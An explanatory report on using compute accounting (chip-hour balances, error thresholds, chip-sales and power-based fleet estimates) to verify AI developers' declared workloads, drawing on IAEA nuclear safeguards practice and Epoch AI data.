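# Reconciling chip purchases, energy use and cloud contracts against declared AI workloads

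## What is compared with what

Compute accounting means measuring how much computation an organisation's AI chips perform and assigning it to particular uses. Companies do it to control costs. AI governance researchers have also proposed using it to check whether an AI developer has told the truth about what it trains and runs. A verifier (a regulator, an auditor or another state) would compare the developer's declared work with evidence of how many chips it has, how much electricity they draw, what cloud contracts it holds and what its accounts show. If the declared work would use much less capacity than the developer has, the verifier would ask for an explanation of the difference.

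In the essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes a rule that would need such a check. Developers should keep building AI tools but should not build autonomous general-purpose AI that outperforms people. Such a system would be an agent, pursuing a goal over many steps by acting through tools with little human direction. Aguirre sorts AI systems by autonomy, generality and intelligence. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but narrow, and AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is very capable but also narrow. The chapter *Engineering the future* places both among the least problematic tools, accepts systems that combine two of the properties if people manage them with care, and rules out systems that fully combine all three. A developer could break this rule in private by training an agent that it never declares or sells.

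### Chips, compute and the fleet

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as an Nvidia graphics processor (GPU) or a Google tensor processing unit (TPU). Compute is the computation that AI chips perform, or could perform, over a period. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as multiplying two numbers. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) is a rate. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) distinguishes the two because total FLOP measure the work a customer has done, while FLOP/s measure the customer's capacity at a given moment.

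A developer's fleet is all the AI chips it can use, owned or rented. Fleets mix chips of different speeds, so analysts convert them to H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing the chips' combined peak rate by that of one Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre GPU. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) calculate that 100 high-end gaming GPUs match 33 H100s for operations on 8-bit integers. The ratio can differ for other number formats, so an H100e figure should include the number format.

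A chip-hour is one AI chip available or working for one hour, and cloud providers bill in this unit. An idle chip uses up chip-hours but performs almost no FLOP.

Developers use chip-hours mainly for training and inference. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference runs a trained model to produce outputs, such as answers for customers. The two overlap in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks by inference and receives scores. Developers also use chip-hours for research, including experiments, evaluations and trial runs that never become products.

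### The balance

With these units, the comparison between a declaration and a fleet takes the form of a balance:

> fleet chip-hours = declared training + declared inference + declared research + documented idle and lost time + remainder

The remainder is what is left after subtracting the other entries. A cluster of 1,000 H100s has 1,000 × 30 × 24 = 720,000 chip-hours over 30 days, which a hypothetical declaration might divide as follows.

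| Entry | Chip-hours | Share of fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Declared training | 250,000 | 34.7% |
| Declared inference | 290,000 | 40.3% |
| Declared research | 90,000 | 12.5% |
| Documented idle and lost time | 60,000 | 8.3% |
| Remainder | 30,000 | 4.2% |
| Fleet | 720,000 | 100% |

A remainder of 30,000 chip-hours equals about 42 chips working all month, or the whole cluster working for 30 hours. A verifier can convert it into operations with the formula that Avellar and Grunewald propose for cloud providers: peak FLOP/s × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips. Utilisation is the share of the peak rate that goes into a model's necessary operations. At the peak rate that Baker and colleagues use for an H100, 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, the cluster could perform at most 5.1 × 10²⁴ operations in the month, and the remainder could account for at most 2.1 × 10²³ of them. Whether a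 remainder of 4.2% of the cluster's chip-hours is meaningful depends on how accurately the verifier knows the other entries.

The entries need fixed definitions before anyone adds them up. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) divides compute at frontier developers into pre-training, mid-training, post-training, evaluation, experimentation, internal inference and external deployment. According to the paper, companies probably already track compute meticulously for cost management and infrastructure planning, and sorting the uses into categories is probably harder. For example, when a company's own coding agents write its training software, one accountant may book the chip-hours as internal inference and another as research. A verifier who does not settle this beforehand may count the hours twice or miss them.

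A developer can also make the remainder small by overstating the chip-hours its declared work needed. Suppose the declared training run needed 200,000 chip-hours and the developer reports 250,000. It can then use the other 50,000, more than the whole remainder, for something else without changing the table. Baker and colleagues would therefore not accept reported hours as they stand. In one of their methods, the verifier divides the number of operations the declared work required by the number an efficiently run chip completes in an hour. This gives the chip-hours the work should have taken, and the verifier adds any reported hours above that figure back to the remainder.

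The remainder can also be negative. If the developer in the example declared 400,000 chip-hours of inference and left the other entries unchanged, the declared uses would exceed the fleet's total by 80,000 chip-hours. Either the inference figure is too high or the developer has chips missing from its list.

### Three false declarations

The balance is best suited to finding undeclared work on a declared cluster. If 42 of the 1,000 chips train an agent all month and the developer leaves this out, their hours are in the fleet total but under no declared use, so they fall into the remainder. A careful violator would instead hide those hours under another entry. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) treats this problem as a test between two hypotheses, that the facility runs its declared workload or that it has replaced inference with a training run. In the second case every chip-hour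 still has a label, so the verifier needs separate evidence of how much inference took place. That evidence may come from the volume of service the developer sold or from measurements at the site. For example, in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a current sensor to catch all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference.

Comparing chip-hours does not reveal work that the developer declares but describes wrongly. Suppose the 250,000 chip-hours of training went into an autonomous agent and the developer calls it a coding tool. Every hour still has an entry, and the remainder stays at 30,000. Better measurement would not help, because chip-hours and FLOP are quantities of arithmetic, and a chip does the same kind of arithmetic whether the model is learning to complete a line of code or to run a business unsupervised. The two models differ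 in their training tasks, in how the developer scores those tasks, and in what the finished model can do, so a verifier has to examine the data, the code or the model to tell them apart.

The balance still has some use here, because it limits the misdescribed work to the size of the declared entry and shows which jobs are large enough to be worth inspecting. Sometimes the size itself is implausible, as in Baker and colleagues' example of a major AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion of compute on weather simulations. But a coding tool and a coding agent may well come from training runs of similar size, and then the quantity doesn't help distinguish them.

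Aguirre's own scheme has the same limit. The essay's *Appendixes* set out five risk tiers in a somewhat softer version of the rule, under which a developer could train a system strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence if a national authority had approved its safety and security plan beforehand. Compute alone decides only the top tier, which covers any model above 10²⁷ FLOP of training or 10²⁰ FLOP/s of inference. The scheme prohibits these models until an international agreement lifts the cap. The example cluster would need about 16 years at peak rate to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. Below the cap, the tier depends on the three properties, which a count of operations cannot establish.

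The appendixes also count compute by model, whereas the balance counts it by fleet. Aguirre's "training compute" includes everything that went into a model, such as data preparation and the training of any larger model that supplied synthetic data, but leaves out discarded trial models. The balance includes those trials but excludes compute the developer used before the period began. A fleet's compute can therefore balance exactly in a month when one of its models passes a legal threshold.

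If the verifier starts from the developer's own list of sites, an undeclared cluster does not affect the balance, because its hours are missing from the fleet and its work is missing from the declaration. The verifier can find it only by estimating the fleet from outside evidence. If sales records show that the developer in the example received 1,300 chips, the fleet has 936,000 chip-hours, and the remainder rises from 30,000 to 246,000. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes such a check, in which authorities would collect several years of sales records from chip makers, distributors and server builders and compare them with the clusters that owners have declared.

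Sales records show who bought a chip, but they are weaker evidence of who runs it now. Avellar and Grunewald describe the 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. According to the charges, the scheme involved illegally shipping servers to China and showing inspectors non-working replicas with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. Chips moved this way add to the fleet of a developer who isn't named on any invoice, while the nominal owner's inventory still looks complete.

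### From cloud bills to verification

Compute accounting began as bookkeeping. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, describes large companies that built internal systems to log compute by project, and cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure that give customers tools to track their spending. It points out that common accounting principles let outsiders compare two firms' finances, but no common standard existed for compute, sometimes not even between divisions of one company. CSET wanted such a standard to improve the management of compute budgets and support responsible oversight of AI.

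A handful of papers moved from budgeting to verification. Baker and colleagues credit Shavit (2023) with a high-level proposal to verify rules on large-scale AI development by monitoring compute. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) gave the task to cloud providers, which would estimate how much compute each customer had used on a given cluster. These estimates were for domestic regulation, and there was no declaration to compare them with.

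Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe the other side of the comparison. In their version, a data centre keeps a registry of what its chips do, lets the verifier check it, for instance by re-running some of the declared work, and then argues that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. They call this last argument non-trivial. It is easiest for the rule they had in mind, a limit on the size of training runs. If the limit were 10²⁵ FLOP, the example cluster's remaining chip-hours would be too few for a violation, because reaching that total would take nearly four years of such remainders at peak rate. A ban on autonomous general agents sets no such number, so someone has to work out how little compute agent training can take before a verifier can call a remainder too small.

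Baker and colleagues, most of them at the policy research organisation RAND, made the comparison explicit. For them compute accounting means estimating the total compute used, estimating how much of it the declared uses explain, and checking that the second figure is a high fraction of the first. They place this inside a larger framework, which they adapted from the International Atomic Energy Agency's practice of checking that a state's nuclear declarations are both correct and complete. It has four subgoals:

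- 1.A: declared work took place as the developer declared it.
- 1.B: declared work has the properties that the rules require.
- 2.A: declared uses account for the compute of known data centres.
- 2.B: nobody has hidden clusters, or large scattered collections of chips, that could serve for violations.

Compute accounting applies to 2.A. Hidden clusters fall under 2.B and need other methods, chiefly tracing chips from the factory onwards. Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because the chip supply chain is narrow and developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites. Agent training declared as tool training falls under 1.A if the developer submits invented data and code, and under 1.B if it submits the real data and code and hopes that nobody examines them closely.

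Baker and colleagues reason that a violator will pick whichever subgoal the verifier checks worst, so a regime is about as strong as its weakest part. They concede that a developer could take a little unexplained compute from known data centres and a little from hidden ones, and stay under the threshold for each. A balance for the whole fleet, with the fleet estimated from outside evidence, has an advantage here because both amounts appear in the same remainder. However, the verifier can't tell from that remainder where the missing hours were used.

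Proposals also differ in the evidence behind the figures. For 2.A, Baker and colleagues rely on sensors that measure quantities such as the chips' power draw. They list financial audits only as a supplement, since a company can forge documents, though forgery becomes harder when employees can report it. Work in 2026 has followed both approaches. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a cryptographic fingerprint of all traffic in and out of a data centre, so that the operator can later show that its declared work matches. Avellar and Grunewald use commercial records. Cloud providers would add up each customer's jobs, check the total against the chip-hours they billed, and report twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald add that providers would need to share information, because a customer could divide its work among several of them.

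All these schemes count compute, although a verifier could in principle count a different input to AI. Baker and colleagues compare the possible inputs on two properties. If an input is used for little besides large-scale AI, the verifier can leave unrelated activities alone, and if it has a large physical footprint, it is hard to hide.

| Input | Specialised to large-scale AI | Physical footprint |
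|---|---|---|
| Compute | Relatively | Relatively large |
| Data | Somewhat | Small |
| Algorithms | Relatively | Small |
| Researchers and engineers | Somewhat | Medium |
| Electricity | Somewhat, in some cases | Relatively large |

Only compute does well on both. A dataset or an algorithm fits on a disk, and staff can work on several things at once. Electricity comes closest, but it has many other uses, and tracing a power plant's output to every user is difficult. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, also argue that compute, as a physical asset, is easier to control verifiably than data or algorithms, though Miles Brundage is an author of both reports.

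The argument for leaving out consumer hardware weakens at smaller scales. If 100 gaming cards match 33 H100s, a verifier who wanted to account for every few dozen AI chips would also have to account for consumer hardware. Baker and colleagues therefore limit their framework to thousands of high-end chips running for several months, a scale well above that of the example cluster.

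## How large a gap must be before it counts

Every entry in the balance is an estimate, so a remainder such as the example cluster's 4.2% includes the errors in all of them. Even a developer that declares everything will almost never have a remainder of exactly zero.

### The error in a remainder

Let F be the fleet's capacity, I the inference, T the training and research, and D the documented idle and lost time. The remainder is then

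> R = F − I − T − D

Each estimate has a standard error, written σ, which measures how far such an estimate typically falls from the true value. If the errors are independent, so that a mistake in one entry gives no hint about a mistake in another, their squares add up:

> σ(R) = √(σ(F)² + σ(I)² + σ(T)² + σ(D)²)

Overestimating inference distorts the remainder in the first formula as much as underestimating the fleet does, so the minus signs do not reduce the error. The following figures are invented for illustration, with the fleet's capacity set at 100.

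| Entry | Estimate | Standard error | Standard error squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet | 100 | 5 | 25 |
| Inference | 50 | 5 | 25 |
| Training and research | 45 | 4.5 | 20.25 |
| Idle and lost time | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Remainder | 0 | 8.6 | 74.25 |

Idle time has the largest relative error of any entry, at 40%, but it adds little to the combined error. If the verifier knew idle time exactly, the combined error would fall only from 8.6 to 8.4. Halving the errors in the other three entries would reduce it to 4.6.

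### From the error to a threshold

The verifier needs an alarm level, a remainder above which it will act. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the measured remainder for a developer with nothing to hide varies around zero and exceeds 1.645 standard errors 5% of the time. With a standard error of 8.6, an alarm level of 1.645 × 8.6, or about 14, would therefore falsely flag such a developer 5% of the time.

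A developer with undeclared work shifts the whole curve upwards. If its undeclared work is exactly 14, the measured remainder falls below the alarm level half the time. For the verifier to miss only 5% of cases, the true amount must lie another 1.645 standard errors above the alarm level:

> detection threshold = (1.645 + 1.645) × σ(R) = 3.29 × 8.6 ≈ 28

The threshold is more than a quarter of the fleet. It equals 3.29 standard errors, which is also the full width of a 90% interval for a normal distribution (1.645 standard errors on each side), so readers of published estimates can use the width of that interval as the threshold.

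| Undeclared work (fleet = 100) | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 31% |
| 15 | 54% |
| 20 | 75% |
| 28 | 95% |

A verifier may still catch smaller amounts, but not reliably. With these errors, a developer that hid 4.2% of its capacity would set off the alarm about one time in eight, compared with one in twenty for an honest developer. To detect 4.2% reliably, the verifier would need a combined standard error of about 1.3% of the fleet.

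### Longer periods, shared causes and larger fleets

Collecting data for longer reduces random error, because random errors differ from month to month and partly cancel. If all the error in the example were random, the standard error over twelve months would be 8.6 ÷ √12, or 2.5% of the year's capacity, and the threshold would fall to about 8%. Systematic errors persist, since a verifier that overestimates utilisation in January will probably do so in December too. If all the error were systematic, the threshold would still be 28% after a year.

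Suppose the remainder is 8 in every month of a year, below the monthly alarm level of 14. The year's total is 96. If the errors are random, the alarm level for the year is 49, and the total is far above it. If the errors are systematic, the alarm level is 170, and the total could come from one wrong assumption repeated twelve times. Real balances contain both kinds of error. With a systematic part of 5 and a random part of 7, which together give the same 8.6, the threshold could never fall below about 16%, however long the verifier waited.

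Errors in different entries can also share a cause. If the verifier uses the same utilisation figure to convert both inference and training into chip-hours, a mistake in that figure pushes both in the same direction. If the two errors are fully correlated, the threshold in the example rises from 28 to 36. A correlation between errors in the fleet and in one of its uses lowers the threshold, because the errors partly cancel in the subtraction, but it can also hide a violation. For instance, if a verifier assumes that half of any fleet serves customers, it will assign half of a hidden cluster's hours to inference, and only the other half will appear in the remainder.

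A fixed percentage threshold also allows more undeclared work as fleets grow. On a cluster of 1,000 H100s, a 28% threshold is about 280 chips. On a fleet of a million H100e, it is about 280,000, which at peak rate could reach Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ training operations in three weeks. To keep the same absolute limit as the fleet grows tenfold, a verifier must make its estimates ten times more precise.

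### How nuclear inspectors handle the same problem

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has faced this difficulty for decades at plants that handle nuclear material as liquid or powder. In its glossary of safeguards terms, the IAEA (2022) defines material unaccounted for (MUF) as the difference between the amount that the books say should be present and the amount that the operator finds when taking stock:

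> MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

Material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero for items that can be counted, such as sealed fuel assemblies, and any other figure calls for an investigation. The IAEA expects some MUF for liquids and powders, because nobody can measure them perfectly. A data centre has both kinds of quantity. Chips can be counted, so a missing server in a declared hall is suspicious without any statistical test. The chip-hours behind each declared use are harder to measure exactly, so some discrepancy is to be expected.

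The IAEA combines the errors of the four terms into a standard error for MUF, much as in the balance above. It treats MUF as statistically significant when it is more than two or three standard errors from zero, and it generally keeps false alarms to around 1% so that inspectors do not spend time on discrepancies with innocent causes. Allowing only 1% false alarms, with 5% misses, would raise the threshold in the example from 28 to 34.

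The IAEA also has reference values, based on operating experience, for the standard error of a balance. They range from 0.2% for uranium enrichment to 25% for stores of waste. The value for plutonium reprocessing, in which a plant dissolves spent reactor fuel and separates out the plutonium, is 1%.

Inspectors compare these errors with a significant quantity, the approximate amount of material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out, which is 8 kg for plutonium. They also consider how quickly a state could turn the material into weapon components: 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three weeks for pure compounds, and one to three months for plutonium still in spent fuel. The shorter this conversion time, the more often inspectors need to check. An annual balance might not reveal the loss of 8 kg of metal until many months after it could have been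 made into weapon components.

#### The Tokai plant

A small percentage error can put the detection threshold above a significant quantity. Japan's reprocessing plant at Tokai had extracted 6.9 tons of plutonium since 1977, or about 270 kg a year, according to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003). If the 1% reference value applies to that throughput, the standard error is 2.7 kg a year and the detection threshold is nearly 9 kg, which is more than a significant quantity.

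The actual discrepancy was larger. In January 2003 the government announced that the plant's total was 206 kg short, according to The Japan Times' *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short* (2003). About two months later it corrected the shortfall to 59 kg. Even 59 kg is more than seven significant quantities, though less than 1% of the plutonium the plant should have extracted.

The figure was a cumulative shipper/receiver difference rather than MUF in the strict sense, according to *核燃料サイクル開発機構 東海再処理施設における計量管理の改善状況* (2003), a paper from Japan's science ministry, MEXT. The power stations had calculated the plutonium in their fuel with a computer code, and the plant measured it after dissolving the fuel. The ministry traced the gap to errors in the code, plutonium left on discarded fuel cladding, and radioactive decay during storage, among other causes. A code can err in the same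 direction for every shipment, so the difference accumulates over 25 years instead of averaging out. A verifier who compares an outside estimate of a developer's fleet with the developer's own records would be in a similar position, with a calculation on one side and a measurement on the other.

Large amounts of material also turn up in unexpected places. In 1994 Japanese officials confirmed that 154 pounds (70 kg) of plutonium had built up as dust inside 17 glove boxes on a fuel production line, according to *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994), in the newsletter of the campaign group WISE. At a smaller plant in Karlsruhe, Germany, the operator filtered its samples before analysing them, which left out the plutonium in undissolved particles. According to Ehinger and Johnson's *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (2009), this omission probably contributed to two gaps, one when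 the fuel arrived and another when the particles passed into the waste.

Larger plants made the problem worse. Ehinger and Johnson report that the Barnwell plant in the United States, with a capacity of 5 tons of fuel a day for 200 to 250 days a year, strained the IAEA's ability to meet its detection goals. Barnwell could have processed as much fuel in a year as Tokai did in 25 years. Assuming Tokai's plutonium yield and a 1% error, Barnwell's annual threshold would have been at least 220 kg of plutonium, or about 28 significant quantities.

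#### Hiding inside the error

The IAEA distinguishes two ways of concealing a removal. In "diversion into MUF", the operator records the loss as material unaccounted for (MUF) and hopes the measurement error is large enough to explain it. In "diversion into D", the operator falsifies the records, and inspectors can discover the loss only by measuring the material themselves. For compute, the first corresponds to leaving agent training in the remainder, and the second to claiming that declared work used more chip-hours than it did.

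*Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory (as at 2004)*, published by the Japanese civic group CNIC, lists 1.0 kg of material unaccounted for (MUF) beside 1.6 kg lost to radioactive decay and 5.9 kg moved to waste, of which 4.3 kg was offset by recoveries from waste. The IAEA warns that an operator can adjust MUF to a convenient figure by misstating losses that nobody verifies. An operator could misstate idle chips and failed runs in a compute balance for the same purpose, so a verifier should not accept these entries without evidence.

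### A significant quantity of compute

By analogy, a significant quantity of compute would be the smallest amount with which a developer might train a prohibited agent. There is no agreed figure. Compute has no obvious equivalent to the minimum amount of plutonium that a weapon needs to work. Baker and colleagues deliberately avoid a precise figure for large-scale compute. They point out that a slightly smaller cluster can usually do the same work by running slightly longer, and that small differences in compute tend to produce small differences in a model's performance.

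The figure would also become outdated, because better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations. Scher and Thiergart count this progress among the main difficulties for verification. The 8 kg figure for plutonium does not have this problem. For an agent, the compute needed also depends on whether the developer starts from scratch or from an existing model. The compute that reinforcement learning adds to an existing model has to be estimated separately.

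Assuming a figure at least shows how precise a verifier would need to be. Suppose a treaty set the significant quantity at 10²⁵ operations, and a developer had 100,000 H100s that reached 30% of their peak rate in training. A training run of that size would take about 6.5% of the fleet's chip-hours in a month. To detect it in a monthly balance with a 5% false-alarm rate and a 5% chance of missing it, the verifier would need a combined standard error of about 2%. That is twice the 1% that the IAEA expects of a plutonium reprocessing plant, but less than a quarter of the 8.6% in the earlier example.

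At the example's threshold of 28%, the same developer could devote about 28,000 chips to the run and finish it in a week, so the twice-yearly reports that Avellar and Grunewald propose for cloud providers could arrive months after the training had ended. A state that diverts plutonium still has to make a weapon from it, whereas a developer can copy and run a trained model immediately. The verifier would therefore have to close the balance more often, but a shorter period gives random errors less time to cancel.

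### What to do about an ambiguous gap

A remainder above the alarm level is a reason to ask questions. Suppose that a verifier checks 20 developers every month for a year, and that one developer-month in a hundred contains undeclared work at the detection threshold. The verifier would expect two or three violations among the 240 balances, and nearly all of them would set off an alarm. About 12 honest balances would also set off an alarm, so only about one alarm in six would be genuine. If an honest developer's errors were random, it would have a 46% chance of at least one alarm during the year. If the errors were systematic, the same honest developers might come under suspicion month after month.

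Dawn reported such a gap at Japan's Tokai plant in January 2003, saying that "enough plutonium to produce 25 nuclear bombs" was unaccounted for, although it attributed most of the deficit to measurement and miscalculation. In UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*, the IAEA's director general said the agency remained confident that nobody had diverted nuclear material from the plant. The IAEA could compare the corrected figures with its own verification data, and in 1996 it had agreed with Japan to take random samples of liquid waste that the plant had sent to storage tanks in earlier years.

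Baker and colleagues set out responses of increasing severity. The first is to request clarification, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts from both sides, as in some arms control agreements. If the answer does not resolve the discrepancy, the verifier can run a focused investigation of the site or activity, for example by sampling more of its workloads or interviewing more of its staff. These investigations also take up the developer's time and money, which gives the developer a reason to keep good records.

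Good records matter more for compute than for plutonium. Inspectors could still sample Tokai's waste tanks years later, but a chip-hour leaves no material behind, and recounting the chips will not show what they did last March. The verifier would need logs of jobs, power and network traffic made at the time, preferably several kinds that a developer would struggle to falsify consistently. At Karlsruhe, inspectors copied readings from the chart recorders of 25 tanks and used them several times to resolve discrepancies, according to Ehinger and Johnson. The data came from the operator, but faking the readings on many recorders at once would have taken great effort.

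If the records leave the gap unexplained, the verifier can ask for more intrusive access. The IAEA can similarly carry out a special inspection, after consulting the state, when the state's explanations and routine inspections do not give it enough information. For AI, Baker and colleagues suggest that compliance tests could first reveal more than a yes or no, and that people could then inspect the declarations directly. As a last resort, the verifier would read the developer's code, which would sacrifice the confidentiality that makes many developers and states willing to accept verification.

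In extreme cases, the verifier could demand that the developer switch off some or all of its clusters during the investigation. This would stop any violation on those clusters, but it would be expensive, and at the error rates given above, most of the affected developers would be innocent. A shutdown therefore needs stronger evidence than one large remainder.

Baker and colleagues also consider partial penalties, or penalties that apply only with some probability, to deter developers from combining several ambiguous violations into a serious one. Such penalties would discourage repeated small gaps even if no single gap proved anything. They would also punish some developers for measurement error, so a verifier would have to rule out systematic error in its own estimates before treating a series of positive gaps as deliberate.

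## Fleet size estimated from chip sales and electrical power

The example balance in the previous section gave the fleet a standard error of 5%. Outsiders can seldom estimate a real developer's fleet that well, because most developers do not publish how many chips they use and most chipmakers do not publish how many they sell. The two main methods of estimating the number start from chipmakers' revenue and from the electricity that data centres can draw. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation, uses both in four linked datasets: Chip Sales (how many chips each designer has sold), Chip Owners (which companies hold them), AI Data Centers (the capacity of particular sites) and Chip Users (how much compute the leading developers have available).

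### From revenue to chips

Nvidia's chips provide more than 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production*. Every quarter Nvidia reports its "compute" revenue, most of which comes from AI chips and servers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for Chip Sales converts this revenue into chips in three steps:

1. Subtract 1–5% for software and cloud services.
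2. Divide the rest among chip models, using Nvidia's remarks to investors about how much each model contributed.
3. Divide each model's revenue by its average price, which comes from press reports and analysts.

For example, Nvidia reported $102.3 billion of compute revenue from February 2024 to January 2025. About 80% of it came from Hopper chips (the H100 and the similar H200). Subtracting 3% for software leaves about $79 billion. At $28,200 per chip, the middle of Epoch AI's price range for 2024, that is about 2.8 million chips. Epoch AI's full model, which works quarter by quarter, gives about 2.7 million, according to its *Methodology* for Chip Owners.

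The price range for that year is $25,000 to $32,000, which would put the count between 2.5 million and 3.2 million. Large buyers negotiate discounts. Nvidia also sells some chips inside complete servers, so part of its revenue per chip pays for other components.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, not counting China. These figures are a good check on Epoch AI's estimates, which were 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The estimated total was only 2% too low, but the Hopper estimate was 7% too high and the Blackwell estimate 15% too low. Because a Blackwell chip counts for about 2.5 H100s, the total in H100e was about 7% too low.

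Estimating the number of Google's TPUs takes more steps, because Google designs them for its own data centres and for renting out. Broadcom, which handles their physical design and production, had about $20 billion of AI semiconductor revenue in 2025. Custom chips made up about 65% of that, and Epoch AI attributes about $12 billion to Google. It then estimates the price of a TPU from the cost of making it and Broadcom's profit margin. For example, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500 at a 60% margin. For the TPU v7, this method gives a price of $9,800 to $14,700, whereas one semiconductor research firm had put it at $8,000.

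Amazon uses its Trainium chips in its own data centres, so there are no sales to count. In January 2026 Epoch AI published an estimate of 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, based largely on the size of two Amazon sites and guesses about their share of the total. Only Amazon's disclosure a month later that it had 1.4 million showed that the estimate was too high by a factor of 1.8.

The last step converts each type of chip into H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) does this using peak rates for 8-bit operations. A Trainium2 performs 1,299 trillion of these a second, so it counts as 0.66 H100e. On this measure, Epoch AI estimates that total sales of the chips it tracks reached about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, with more than 10 million sold that year.

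### From chips to owners

Nvidia often sells to server makers such as Dell and Supermicro, so its direct customers may not be the companies that run the chips. But it tells investors roughly how much of its data-centre revenue comes from the largest cloud companies, usually about half. Epoch AI combines these disclosures with estimates from Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia, and attributes about 21% of Nvidia's 2024 data-centre revenue to Microsoft, 11% to Meta, and 8% each to Amazon and Google. The biggest buyers pay 5–10% less than others, so they get 3–6% more chips per dollar than the average price implies.

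Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at around 5 million H100 equivalents, about a quarter of the world total. Five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle) together own over 70%.

Some of the error in these figures is shared by all owners. Epoch AI's *FAQ* notes that two companies' intervals can overlap even when their ranking is fairly certain, because both intervals include the uncertainty about Nvidia's total sales. If that total is too high, the estimate of every owner's fleet is too high. A verifier using these estimates could therefore find an unexplained remainder at several honest developers at once.

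### From megawatts to chips

Estimates from electricity start with the power that a company or site can draw. Some of it runs cooling, lighting and power supplies, and the rest, called IT power, runs the computing equipment. The ratio of total power to IT power is the power usage effectiveness (PUE). Operators normally report PUE as an average over a period, and Google's was 1.09 in 2025. For counting chips the relevant figure is the ratio at peak capacity, which is usually a little higher because cooling needs more power on hot days. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for AI Data Centers assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for most others. The conversion is then:

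> IT power = total power ÷ peak PUE
>
> chips = IT power ÷ (server power per chip × 1.14)
>
> H100e = chips × 8-bit rate relative to an H100

The factor of 1.14 covers computing equipment outside the AI servers. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, but its share of a server's power is 1,275 watts, and the factor raises this to 1,454. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, disclosed both its chip count and its power, so the formula can be checked against its figures. In 2024 it added 197,000 chips and 290 megawatts (MW), or 1,472 watts per chip. Epoch AI believes that nearly all of these chips were H100s and H200s. If so, the formula's estimate was about 1% too low.

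#### Evidence about a site's power

Developers rarely publish the power of each site, so Epoch AI estimates it from cooling equipment. Large AI data centres produce so much heat that this equipment usually stands outside or on the roof, where satellites can photograph it. The type of equipment, the number of fans and their diameter indicate how much heat it can remove, and therefore how much power the computers can use. At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each implied 210.5 MW of cooling, and the water flow listed in a permit implied about 212 MW.

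Results are not always so close. By Epoch AI's own analysis, 80% of its IT power estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. When it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, it estimated 1.5 gigawatts (GW), which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Some standard Amazon buildings can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips but have no obvious cooling equipment outside.

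Permits and grid records help where images are ambiguous. Backup diesel generators need air-quality permits in the United States, and the applications often list their number and capacity. Operators usually install enough generators to run the whole site, though at the largest AI data centres the backup is increasingly smaller than the peak load. Applications for gas turbines can also include blueprints and the owner's name. MISO, a grid operator, has published announcements of large new loads, many of them data centres. Because permits only describe plans, Epoch AI compares them with images of what the operator has built.

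Even so, its database covers only about 45% of the AI compute running worldwide, with a 90% interval of 30% to 78%. Sites below 100 MW are the hardest to find, and together they could hold a lot of compute.

#### Stargate Abilene

For example, Epoch AI has six estimates of total power per building at the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, where Oracle provides compute for OpenAI. The estimates are based on reported capacity, cooling equipment and chips, and range from 139 to 190 MW. Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. It estimates that the whole campus had 590 MW in March 2026, which matches about four buildings at 147 MW each.

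| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Total power | 4 × 147 MW | 588 MW |
| IT power | 588 MW ÷ 1.4 | 420 MW |
| Blackwell chips in GB200 servers | 420 MW ÷ 2,090 W | 201,000 |
| Compute | 201,000 × 2.53 | 508,000 H100e |

The published figure is about 510,000 H100e. With the lowest and highest of the six power estimates, the same calculation gives 481,000 and 657,000.

The *Methodology* for Chip Owners, however, describes the 590 MW as IT power. This is probably a mistake, because with no overhead to remove, the campus would hold about 714,000 H100e. The distinction matters because Epoch AI uses Abilene's ratio, 864 H100e per MW, to check its estimate of CoreWeave's fleet, and CoreWeave's megawatts are IT power. The two estimates agree to within about 6%, but that agreement is weak evidence if Abilene's megawatts include cooling.

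### Estimates for four developers

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives OpenAI, which has disclosed its total power, the highest median estimate in its dataset for December 2025.

| Developer | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Width of interval ÷ median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 97% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 74% |
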